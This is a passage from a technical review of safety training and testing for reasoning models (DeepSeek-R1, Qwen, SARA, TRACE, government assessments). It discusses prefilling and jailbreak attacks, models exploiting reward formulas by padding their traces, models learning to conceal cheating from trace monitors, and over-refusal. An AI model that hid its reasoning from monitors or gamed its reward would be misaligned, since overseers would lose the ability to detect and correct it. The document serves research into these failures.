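If $g_s = (1, -1)$ and $g_r = (0, 1)$, the corrected update is $(1, 0)$, which keeps the part of $g_s$ that doesn't affect reasoning. The paper claims that this effectively eliminates the harm to reasoning. Average performance held up well, but the 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 39.8 to 33.7. The full R1's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

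### Deceptive safety alignment

*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) measures the deceptive safety alignment rate, which is the share of responses in which only one of the trace and the answer is safe. A trace counts as safe if Qwen3Guard judges it safe as a whole, or if at least one sentence recognizes the harmful intent and refuses, stops or redirects because of it. A sentence that notes the danger but goes on to help doesn't count. Qwen3Guard also judges whether the answer is safe.

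On StrongREJECT's 313 harmful prompts, the rate was 23.6% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 and 26.2% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from it. A newer 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, based on Qwen3, had a rate of 2.6%. On 500 harmful prompts from SafeChain, the three models' rates were 22.4%, 20.2% and 15.0%, respectively.

Zhou and colleagues also tried prefilling, in which an attacker writes the beginning of the model's trace. This is easy with open weights because the user controls everything the model receives. Prefilling raised the newer model's rate on StrongREJECT from 2.6% to 33.2%. The paper reports that the rate rose for every model, but in its table the 14-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 26.2% to 25.6%.

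"Deceptive" is a strong word for a model that starts reasoning toward a harmful answer and then refuses, because anyone reading the trace can see it correct itself. Kim and Kumar trained for something similar and found that it made answers more robust. The measure is also lenient in one respect, because a single good sentence makes a trace count as safe even if it contains doses elsewhere.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complicates the case for scoring traces. It had a harmfulness rate of zero on StrongREJECT, and 99% of its traces contained a sentence in which the model recognized the danger and acted on it. If OpenAI didn't directly supervise the model's traces, a developer can get traces like these without penalizing bad ones during reinforcement learning. OpenAI did train the model to reason about safety rules before answering, and that may be the better approach.

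### What changes when the reward covers the trace

Zhou and colleagues propose their own reward, SARA, which covers both parts of the response. On a harmful prompt it is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\, R_{\text{trace}} \cdot \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, R_{\text{answer}}$$

where $R_{\text{trace}}$ and $R_{\text{answer}}$ are safety scores between 0 and 1 from a guard classifier, $N$ is the number of sentences in the trace, and $k$ is the number of sentences before the first one that recognizes the danger and acts on it. If no sentence does so, $k = N$ and the trace earns nothing.

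Suppose a ten-sentence trace on the dog question scores 0.9 for safety and the answer scores 1. If the model first recognizes the danger in the third sentence, $k = 2$ and the reward is 0.86. If it does so only in the ninth, the reward is 0.59. A model can exploit this formula by padding the trace after it has recognized the danger, since that increases $N$ without changing $k$. Stretching the trace to 40 sentences would raise the 0.86 to about 0.93. Opening every trace on a harmful prompt with a stock warning would earn an even higher reward.

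The paper's most useful experiment trains the newer DeepSeek model with different parts of this reward and keeps everything else the same. All values in the table are percentages, and higher is better. "Recognition" is the share of traces with a sentence in which the model recognizes the danger and acts on it. "Agreement" is the share of responses in which the trace and answer are both safe or both unsafe.

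| What the reward scores | Normal: safe answers | Normal: recognition | Normal: agreement | Prefilled: safe answers | Prefilled: recognition | Prefilled: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 79.8 | 56.6 | 85.0 | 87.9 | 52.4 | 66.8 |
| Answer only | 98.8 | 71.0 | 96.3 | 99.4 | 57.8 | 70.9 |
| Safety of the trace only | 97.4 | 65.4 | 96.0 | 99.4 | 64.2 | 84.4 |
| Recognition only | 87.4 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 93.3 | 71.6 | 81.5 |
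| All three (SARA) | 95.4 | 72.8 | 96.4 | 97.4 | 75.1 | 85.3 |

With normal prompts, scoring the trace made very little difference. Scoring only the answer raised recognition from 56.6% to 71.0%, almost as high as the full reward did, and made the answers slightly safer. This result is good evidence that an answer-only reward changes the trace.

Under prefilling, agreement was 85.3% with the full reward and 70.9% with the answer-only reward. Answers were a little less safe with the full reward, so the gain is in the traces. That gain is probably valuable for open-weight models, where attackers can write the start of a trace and read the rest, but it might not be worth much for a hosted model with hidden traces.

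The recognition figures are somewhat suspect because the same judge measured recognition and supplied that part of the reward. Zhou and colleagues report that the judge agreed with people 95% of the time, but the model may still have learned to write sentences that the judge scores highly. The results for the safety of the answers are more reliable, since Granite Guardian supplied the reward and Qwen3Guard did the testing.

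Zhou and colleagues also found that, in several models, internal activity differs more between harmful and harmless prompts at the start of the answer than at the start of the trace. They take this as a sign that answer-only rewards concentrate safety in the answer. A simpler explanation is that the model has already reasoned about the prompt when it begins the answer, and should have learned something about it by then.

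### How well guards judge traces

A reward that covers the trace also needs a judge that can read one. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guard classifiers on prompts, traces and answers in Chinese and English. Most guards did best on prompts and worst on traces. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Guard | Prompts | Traces | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
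| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 88.3 | 72.0 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| PolyGuard, 8B | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |

The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which Qwen used for its reward, scores 72.0 on the traces in TRACE, compared with the 84.0 that Qwen reported on its own test. Some of the difference may come from TRACE's labels, which were decided by a majority vote of three language models, or by people when no model could quote valid evidence. Still, if precision and recall are equal, misses rise from 16 to 28 in every 100 harmful cases, and false alarms rise from 16 to 28 in every 100 flagged cases.

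False alarms are a particular problem under Qwen's hybrid reward, because a flagged trace caps the reward however good the answer is. If the guard flags traces that name a sedative only to explain its danger, the model might learn to avoid thinking about the danger. The model would then be no safer, although it would not be concealing its reasoning.

Wu and colleagues also had the guards quote the text that justified each verdict. The best score on traces was only 14.9%, measured by overlap with the reference evidence. If a guard can't identify the harmful passage, the developer can't tell whether it flagged a dose, a plan or a warning.

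TRACE gives little evidence of how often current reasoning models write unsafe traces. Of its 5,000 traces, 46% are unsafe, compared with 45% of the answers. But two of the four models that wrote them had been modified to stop refusing, and many of the prompts were harmless. TRACE does include examples of unsafe traces from unmodified models. In one, Qwen3-8B works through detailed ways to get around a drug test and then refuses to help.

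### Dangerous text and hidden intentions

Penalizing harmful content in a trace can remove dangerous text, and it can also teach the model to conceal what it intends to do. Much of the argument about scoring traces conflates these two effects, but a developer could easily get one without the other. Whether or not a trace contains dangerous details such as doses, it can still show openly that the model plans to give the user what they asked for.

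Removing harmful text from the trace is worthwhile for an open model even if the model's intentions stay the same, because users can no longer get details such as doses from it. The penalty very likely removes some of this text. But R1's HarmBench results show that plenty remained after DeepSeek's training, and none of these studies reports how much usable harmful detail the traces contained before and after training.

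Whether the penalty leads to concealment should depend on what else the reward encourages. In OpenAI's experiment, the tests still rewarded cheating, so the model had a strong incentive to continue. DeepSeek-R1 had much less incentive to hide anything on a safety prompt. A clean trace could raise its reward, but only the safety reward model scored those responses, so a harmful answer earned nothing for being useful.

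Qwen's hybrid reward is closer to OpenAI's setup. If the guard misses a harmful answer, the response keeps its full helpfulness score unless the trace reveals the harm. The highest-scoring way to comply with a harmful request is therefore to write an answer that the guard misses and a trace that doesn't mention the plan. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL may not have learned to do this, because it could get a high reward more easily by writing helpful, safe answers, and its results suggest that it often did.

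More worryingly, a model that learns to keep its traces presentable on questions about poison might also do so when it is cheating on a programming task, which the developer would want to know about. SAVeR² and SARA don't settle this, because their tests on harmful requests check whether the model recognizes in its trace the danger in what the user wants, not whether it conceals its own plans.

### How to test for concealment

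Neither DeepSeek nor Qwen reports testing its model for concealment. DeepSeek's comparison of hidden and visible traces measures harmful content rather than concealment.

Qwen3-4B would be a good place to start, since the model, the guard and the training prompts are all public. A researcher could compare the original model with three newly trained copies, using the same helpfulness score and refusal cap for each:

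1. The guard scores only the answer.
2. The guard scores the trace and the answer, as Qwen did.
3. The guard scores the answer, and a separate judge penalizes usable harmful details in the trace but ignores statements about what the model intends to do.

The answer-only copy is essential because any safety training is likely to change the traces somewhat. Comparing Qwen3-4B-SafeRL with the original Qwen3-4B would not separate the effect of scoring the trace from the effects of the rest of the training.

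The researcher would then give all four models tasks on which they sometimes misbehave in ways that can be confirmed without reading the trace, such as programming problems with tests that are easy to cheat. One monitor would get the traces and actions, and another would get only the actions. OpenAI has released datasets and code from its work on monitorability, which could supply some of the tasks.

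If scoring the trace removes only dangerous text, the monitor should catch about as much cheating in the second copy as in the first. If both copies cheat equally often but the monitor catches less of it in the second, scoring the trace has probably led that copy to conceal its cheating. If the third copy doesn't have this problem, the developer can keep the doses out of the trace without losing the ability to monitor it.

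With 200 confirmed cases of cheating from each copy, a drop in detection from 90% to 80% would be nearly three standard errors, so the test wouldn't need to be enormous. The researcher would also need several training runs per copy, since any one run might be unusual, and should test each model at several points during training. Baker and colleagues found that a little pressure on the trace helped but a lot backfired, so a single test after a short run could miss the problem.

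Repeating the experiment on the full R1 would be expensive, though Sun and colleagues trained it for 500 steps on 1,024 Huawei chips. DeepSeek could more cheaply run the same monitoring tests on the checkpoint from just before R1's last 400 steps. That wouldn't isolate the effect of the safety reward, because DeepSeek added the helpfulness reward at the same time. But if the traces were equally easy to monitor before and after those steps, DeepSeek's training of R1 would be much less worrying.

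## Measuring unsafe answers against refusals

A model can lower its unsafe rate by giving better answers or by refusing more often, and a single safety score usually can't show which happened. DeepSeek's in-house safety test counts unsafe answers and refusals separately. It also covers R1 with and without the risk control system, and the results differ so much that a safety figure for R1 means little unless the reader knows whether the system was on.

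### DeepSeek's in-house test

DeepSeek sorted its test questions into four groups: discrimination, illegal behaviour, harmful behaviour and ethics. These contain 28 narrower categories, such as cybercrime, privacy violations and academic ethics. For each category, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese by hand and translated them into English, making 1,120 in all. Every category counts equally, however rarely people ask about it, so the overall unsafe rate doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would get an unsafe answer.

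GPT-4o labelled each response unsafe, safe or rejected, with specialized prompts for different kinds of question. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that people agreed with more than 95% of a sample of these labels. The other models in the test are from 2024 and early 2025. All values below are percentages, and the "safe" column is what remains after subtracting the other two from 100:

| Model | Unsafe | Rejected | Safe |
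|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 85.7 |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 40.6 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 17.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 13.8 | 5.4 | 80.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 8.1 | 74.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 5.3 | 25.4 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2 | 5.6 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 8.5 | 27.3 | 64.2 |

Claude and o1 had similar unsafe rates, but o1 refused half the questions and Claude refused very few. Someone who saw only the unsafe rates would think the two models were about equally good.

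DeepSeek's figures for other companies' models include the effects of any filters those companies run, so the filtered R1 is the fairer comparison with Claude and o1. For someone choosing weights to download, the more relevant comparison is between the unfiltered R1 and Qwen2.5. Those two models refused about equally often, but Qwen2.5 gave unsafe answers only a little more than half as often as R1, so refusing less does not by itself explain R1's high unsafe rate.

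Small gaps in the table don't mean much. The filtered R1 and o1 differ by half a percentage point, or about six questions. If 5% of GPT-4o's labels were wrong, 56 questions would be mislabeled.

### The risk control system

In DeepSeek's risk control system, V3 reviews the conversations that the keyword list flags. It writes an analysis and lists by number any of the eleven safety standards that R1's response breaks.

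The keyword step presumably saves money, since V3 reviews only some of the conversations. But if a query contains none of the keywords, V3 never reviews the response, however dangerous it is. The review also happens after R1 has responded, so a user may read the text as it appears, before the system retracts it.

Some of the eleven standards cover much more than dangerous content. For example, a response can break them by predicting an earthquake or promising to phone the user. So the filter could easily retract some answers that GPT-4o would have rated safe.

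The filter had its largest effect on questions about illegal behaviour. R1's unsafe rate there fell from 28.9% to 6.6%, and its rejection rate rose from 8.6% to 39.1%. DeepSeek concludes that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on illegal behaviour and on ethics. That conclusion is reasonable for the hosted service, but without the filter, R1 had the highest unsafe rate on illegal behaviour of any model compared.

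Rebuilding the filter for downloaded weights takes some work because DeepSeek published the review prompt but not the keyword list. A faithful copy would also need to run V3, which is about as large as R1. A small guard classifier such as Qwen3Guard would need much less compute, but its mistakes would determine which harmful answers get through.

### What a refusal is worth

The filter cut R1's unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5%, but also cut its safe answers from 69.2% to 64.2%. If R1 would have written the same responses either way, the filter turned 21.7 of every 100 responses into refusals, replacing a net 16.7 unsafe answers and 5.0 safe ones.

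Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a refusal is worth. Suppose a safe answer earns 1 point, an unsafe one earns nothing, and a refusal earns $c$. The score is then

$$\text{score} = \text{safe} + c \cdot \text{rejected}$$

DeepSeek chose a value for $c$ in another of its tests, which covers many languages. It gave 5 points for a safe answer, 4 for a rejection and 0 for an unsafe answer, so $c = 0.8$. With the same rule on the in-house test, R1 alone scores 73.7 and the filtered service scores 86.0. (These scores, and the others in this discussion of $c$, are arithmetic on DeepSeek's table and not results that DeepSeek reports.)

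If refusals earn nothing, the order reverses, and R1 alone wins by 69.2 to 64.2. The two are equal when

$$69.2 + 5.6c = 64.2 + 27.3c$$

which gives $c \approx 0.23$. So the filter improves the score as long as a refusal is worth at least 23% of a safe answer. That seems a low bar for questions about drug manufacturing, but perhaps not for a student who asks about academic ethics and gets no help.

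The reversal also depends on giving an unsafe answer zero points, even though it can do real damage. Suppose refusals still earn nothing but each unsafe answer loses $p$ points. R1 alone then scores $69.2 - 25.2p$ and the filtered service scores $64.2 - 8.5p$, so the filtered service scores higher once $p$ is above about 0.30. A developer would prefer R1 without the filter on these questions only if they thought that refusals are nearly useless and that unsafe answers do very little harm.

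DeepSeek's value of 0.8 for a refusal is generous. A model that refused every question would score 80, higher than R1 alone and GPT-4o (74.6). The collapsed model that Qwen trained with its guard-only reward would also do well under this rule, because a test made up of risky questions doesn't penalize refusals of harmless ones.

DeepSeek gave refusals even more credit on two public safety benchmarks, Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench, where it counted the filter's refusals as fully safe. On HarmBench, the filter raised R1's score from 35.0% to 89.3%, and some of that gain would disappear if refusals earned only partial credit. How refusals are scored matters even more for o1. Its in-house score would be 40.6 with no credit for refusals, the lowest of the eight configurations in the table, and 91.0 with full credit, which is higher than Claude's.

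No single value of $c$ is correct, because a refusal does more harm in some settings than in others. Developers should publish the three percentages, as DeepSeek did here, so that readers can choose their own value of $c$.

### Fifty languages

For the multilingual test, DeepSeek translated the same questions into 50 languages. It translated the full set for common languages and a sample for less common ones, making 9,330 questions in all. These are the average scores under the 5-4-0 rule:

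| Model | Without risk control | With risk control |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.2 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.3 | 86.5 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 88.3 and GPT-4o scored 75.2. R1's two scores are within half a point of the 73.7 and 86.0 calculated for Chinese and English alone, so R1 was about as safe across all 50 languages as in those two. It is a little surprising that the filter helped so much, since its first step matches keywords, and DeepSeek doesn't explain how it did this in so many languages.

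DeepSeek labels a language "high-risk" for a model that scores below 60 in it. R1 had no such languages even without the filter, while unfiltered V3 had one and GPT-4o had two. This is mildly reassuring, though the test averaged only about 187 questions per language, with fewer in the rarer ones. A model could also avoid the label by refusing every question in a language, which would score 80.

### Jailbreaks

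DeepSeek then combined its test questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates, which are texts designed to get around a model's safety training. The results were:

| Model | Unsafe | Rejected | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.2 | 21.9 | 51.9 |
| OpenAI o1 | 12.1 | 79.8 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o | 30.4 | 57.3 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 29.7 | 25.2 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.4 | 8.9 | 54.7 |
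| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 2.3 | 46.5 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.9 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 4.3 | 87.3 | 8.4 |

Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of the jailbreak prompts, up from 25.2% on the plain questions, and it refused less often. Part of the rise could come from the judging, because DeepSeek changed GPT-4o's instructions to make it look harder for signs of manipulation. But GPT-4o judged the other models' jailbroken responses in the same way, and their unsafe rates were all less than half of R1's.

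With the filter, 4.3% of responses were unsafe and 87.3% were refusals. The filter improves the score if a refusal is worth more than about 4% of a safe answer. This threshold is so low because R1 gave few safe answers without the filter.

The two filtered DeepSeek services have similarly low unsafe rates, but V3 gave a safe answer 51.2% of the time and R1 only 8.4%. A filter can't replace the bad answers it blocks with good ones, so a company that hosts its model behind a good filter still has a reason to train the model itself for safety. Without that training, users will get a refusal in place of many useful warnings.

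### What the results say about the harmlessness reward

DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model. R1 gave more unsafe answers than V3, by 7.6 percentage points on the plain questions and by 49.5 points under jailbreaks. These gaps would be strong evidence against the harmlessness reward if it were the only difference between the two models, but they also differ in other ways.

R1 and V3 differ in much more than the harmlessness reward. R1 went through long reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, learned from a different mix of examples and writes a reasoning trace before it answers. V3 was trained separately as a chat model. Any of these differences could explain the gap in their unsafe rates, and the reward may even have narrowed it. R1's unsafe rate might have been 35% before the last 400 training steps, for example, which would mean the reward helped a great deal.

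With fairly little effort, DeepSeek could run the test on the checkpoint it saved just before the final stage of reinforcement learning. It already reports that checkpoint's scores on programming problems of different difficulty. Comparing the checkpoint with the final model wouldn't isolate the effect of the safety reward, but it would be far more informative than a comparison with V3.

After DeepSeek's training, R1 had very little resistance to jailbreaks, however much it had before. That would be unsurprising if R1 trained on only about 1,000 safety prompts and few of them were adversarial. R1 refused only 5.6% of the plain questions, fewer than V3 did, so the training didn't cause the kind of collapse that Qwen saw.

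### China's required refusal rates

A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has to worry about refusing both too little and too much. The Standardization Administration of China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Zhejiang University helped draft it. It builds on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document (TC260-003) from TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee.

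The standard requires a service to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal or "unhealthy" information, and to answer all others. According to *TC260 National AI Standards*, a compliance guide from Tech Jacks Solutions, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Each set is a sample of 300 questions from a bank of 500, so the model must refuse at least 285 questions in the first set and at most 15 in the second.

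Using both tests would identify a model that refuses everything, because it would pass the first and completely fail the second. Qwen's guard-only model refused about half or more of the harmless prompts in its test set, so it would probably fail the second test too.

However, the first threshold could discourage safe completions. If a user asks an obviously extreme question and the model responds with a careful warning and some harmless advice, this is the best possible result in DeepSeek's in-house test. A tester who wants a refusal might count it as a failure. A developer that expects this kind of test has good reason to reward plain refusals, at least on the worst questions.

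The standard also requires that at least 90% of sampled model output contain none of 31 listed types of risk. It defines model-generated content as text that comes directly from the model without further processing, so a filter like DeepSeek's apparently shouldn't count towards the 90%. On DeepSeek's test, 74.8% of R1's unfiltered responses were safe or rejected. This result suggests that a company can't rely on a filter alone to meet the standard, though R1 might still pass the official test, which uses different questions and rules.

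GB/T standards are recommended, not mandatory, but this one supports the process companies use to register their services with the authorities. Its definition of a service provider covers organizations and individuals that offer AI through an interface, so the standard seems to place no duty on someone who runs downloaded weights in private.

### High refusal rates with weak jailbreak resistance

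Newer Chinese models can refuse far more often than R1 did. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ELBench*, tested nine models as possible tutors and teaching assistants. Among other things, they measured how often each model declined requests it should refuse, redirected harmful requests constructively, answered harmless questions that sound sensitive and resisted jailbreaks. These are the success rates of the seven general-purpose models, in percent:

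| Model | Refusing | Redirecting | Harmless questions | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97.0 | 99.3 | 100 | 67.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.7 | 97.3 | 100 | 43.0 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 61.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.4 | 98.0 | 100 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.0 | 83.9 | 100 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

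The three models that refused plain requests most often, all Chinese, resisted jailbreaks only moderately well at best. GPT-5.4 refused least often and resisted every jailbreak. ByteDance's Doubao also resisted every jailbreak and Google's Gemini did not, so the pattern isn't purely national. But a high refusal rate on plain requests doesn't guarantee much resistance to jailbreaks.

The low refusal rates of the American models are less alarming than they look, partly because some of the requests that count as "should refuse" concern state governance, core values, ethnicity or religion. Jiang and colleagues separated these region-specific requests from those that would be harmful anywhere, and found that the gap between the Chinese and American models was 28.9 points wider on the region-specific ones. The paper acknowledges that a high score on these requests measures conformity with one jurisdiction's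 rules.

Second, a response that doesn't refuse isn't necessarily harmful. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored at least 98% when asked to redirect a harmful request, so they may have answered some of the requests they were supposed to decline with warnings or safer alternatives. A three-way label like DeepSeek's would have shown how often this happened, but the published scores don't. The Chinese models still refused more of the requests that would be harmful anywhere, so these explanations may not account for the whole difference.

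The near-perfect scores on harmless questions suggest that none of these models over-refuses much, but also that the questions were too easy to separate the models. The benchmark may also have classed political questions as ones to refuse, which would hide any over-refusal of them.

Jiang and colleagues also found that models with higher safety scores tended to score lower on practical teaching (correlation −0.83), and suggest that refusal training makes a model less open. This is fairly weak evidence, because it comes from nine models made by different companies. A better comparison is between two other models in the test, an education model called InnoSpark and a version of it with extra safety training. The safety-trained version refused 99.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the original, and their teaching scores were almost identical at 87.3 and 87.5. The safety-trained version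 scored lower on general capability, at 68.0 compared with 74.2, so the extra training may have weakened other abilities.

### Government tests of released weights

The most recent government test covers Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the test together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop software exploits or attack a simulated company network. It completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, and completed all 32 in one of ten attempts. Weak safeguards matter more in Kimi K3 than they did in R1 because Kimi K3 can do more for an attacker.

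Earlier that month, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) showed how much a refusal rate can depend on the task. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from Z.ai, another Chinese developer. CAISI gave it 30 single requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose, and the model refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten exploit development tasks, which ran for up to 300 messages each.

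The second result isn't necessarily a failure, because security professionals also develop exploits. CAISI wrote explicit bad intentions into the 30 single requests for that reason. But someone who wants help with an attack could leave out the motive and ask only for the work. DeepSeek's in-house questions would miss this kind of misuse, because they test a model's answers to questions, not its actions over a long task.

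CAISI also measured how much relevant detail each response contained, which DeepSeek's three labels don't measure. A jailbroken model may appear to comply but write something vague or useless. Jailbreaks often reduced the detail in GLM-5.2's responses. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested.

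The comparison with American models has the same complication as DeepSeek's table, because CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers without adding a filter but tested the American ones with their companies' filters switched on. This is a sensible way to measure what a user can get from each model, but it can't show which models had better safety training. CAISI also notes that people can modify open weights to remove refusals altogether, so its results show only the minimum that a determined user could obtain.

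CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, covers political censorship instead of harmful requests. CAISI asked questions in four languages and measured how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points the answers agreed with. The answers agreed with about 26% in Chinese, similar to an updated version of DeepSeek-R1, and 7% in English. A refusal rate would miss this agreement, because a model can repeat a talking point without refusing anything. The difference between languages is also a reason not to test a Chinese model only in English.

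These tests have been useful, but governments have been slow to publish the results. A former US official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months. The same article says that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model that the UK institute assessed individually. When NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, announced its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, the US Commerce Secretary described it as a study of "American vs. adversary AI". That description doesn't justify dismissing the measurements, but it does make it more important for other groups to repeat them.

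### A checklist for testing a trained model

1. **Use harmful and harmless prompts, and report them separately.** Some of the harmless ones should sound dangerous, and some of the harmful ones should contain jailbreaks. For each set, give the unsafe, refused and safe percentages. The harmless set needs to be reasonably large: if a model refuses none of 250 prompts, its true refusal rate could still be about 1%.
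2. **Use at least two judges.** One of them should have no connection to the training reward, and people should read a sample of the responses on which the judges disagree. Qwen's two judges differed by 14 percentage points on Qwen3-4B-SafeRL.
3. **Score the reasoning trace and the final answer separately.** Hiding the trace from the judge raised the unfiltered R1's HarmBench score by 23 points.
4. **Test with and without filters.** The filtered result should state which filter the developer used and how many safe answers it blocked.
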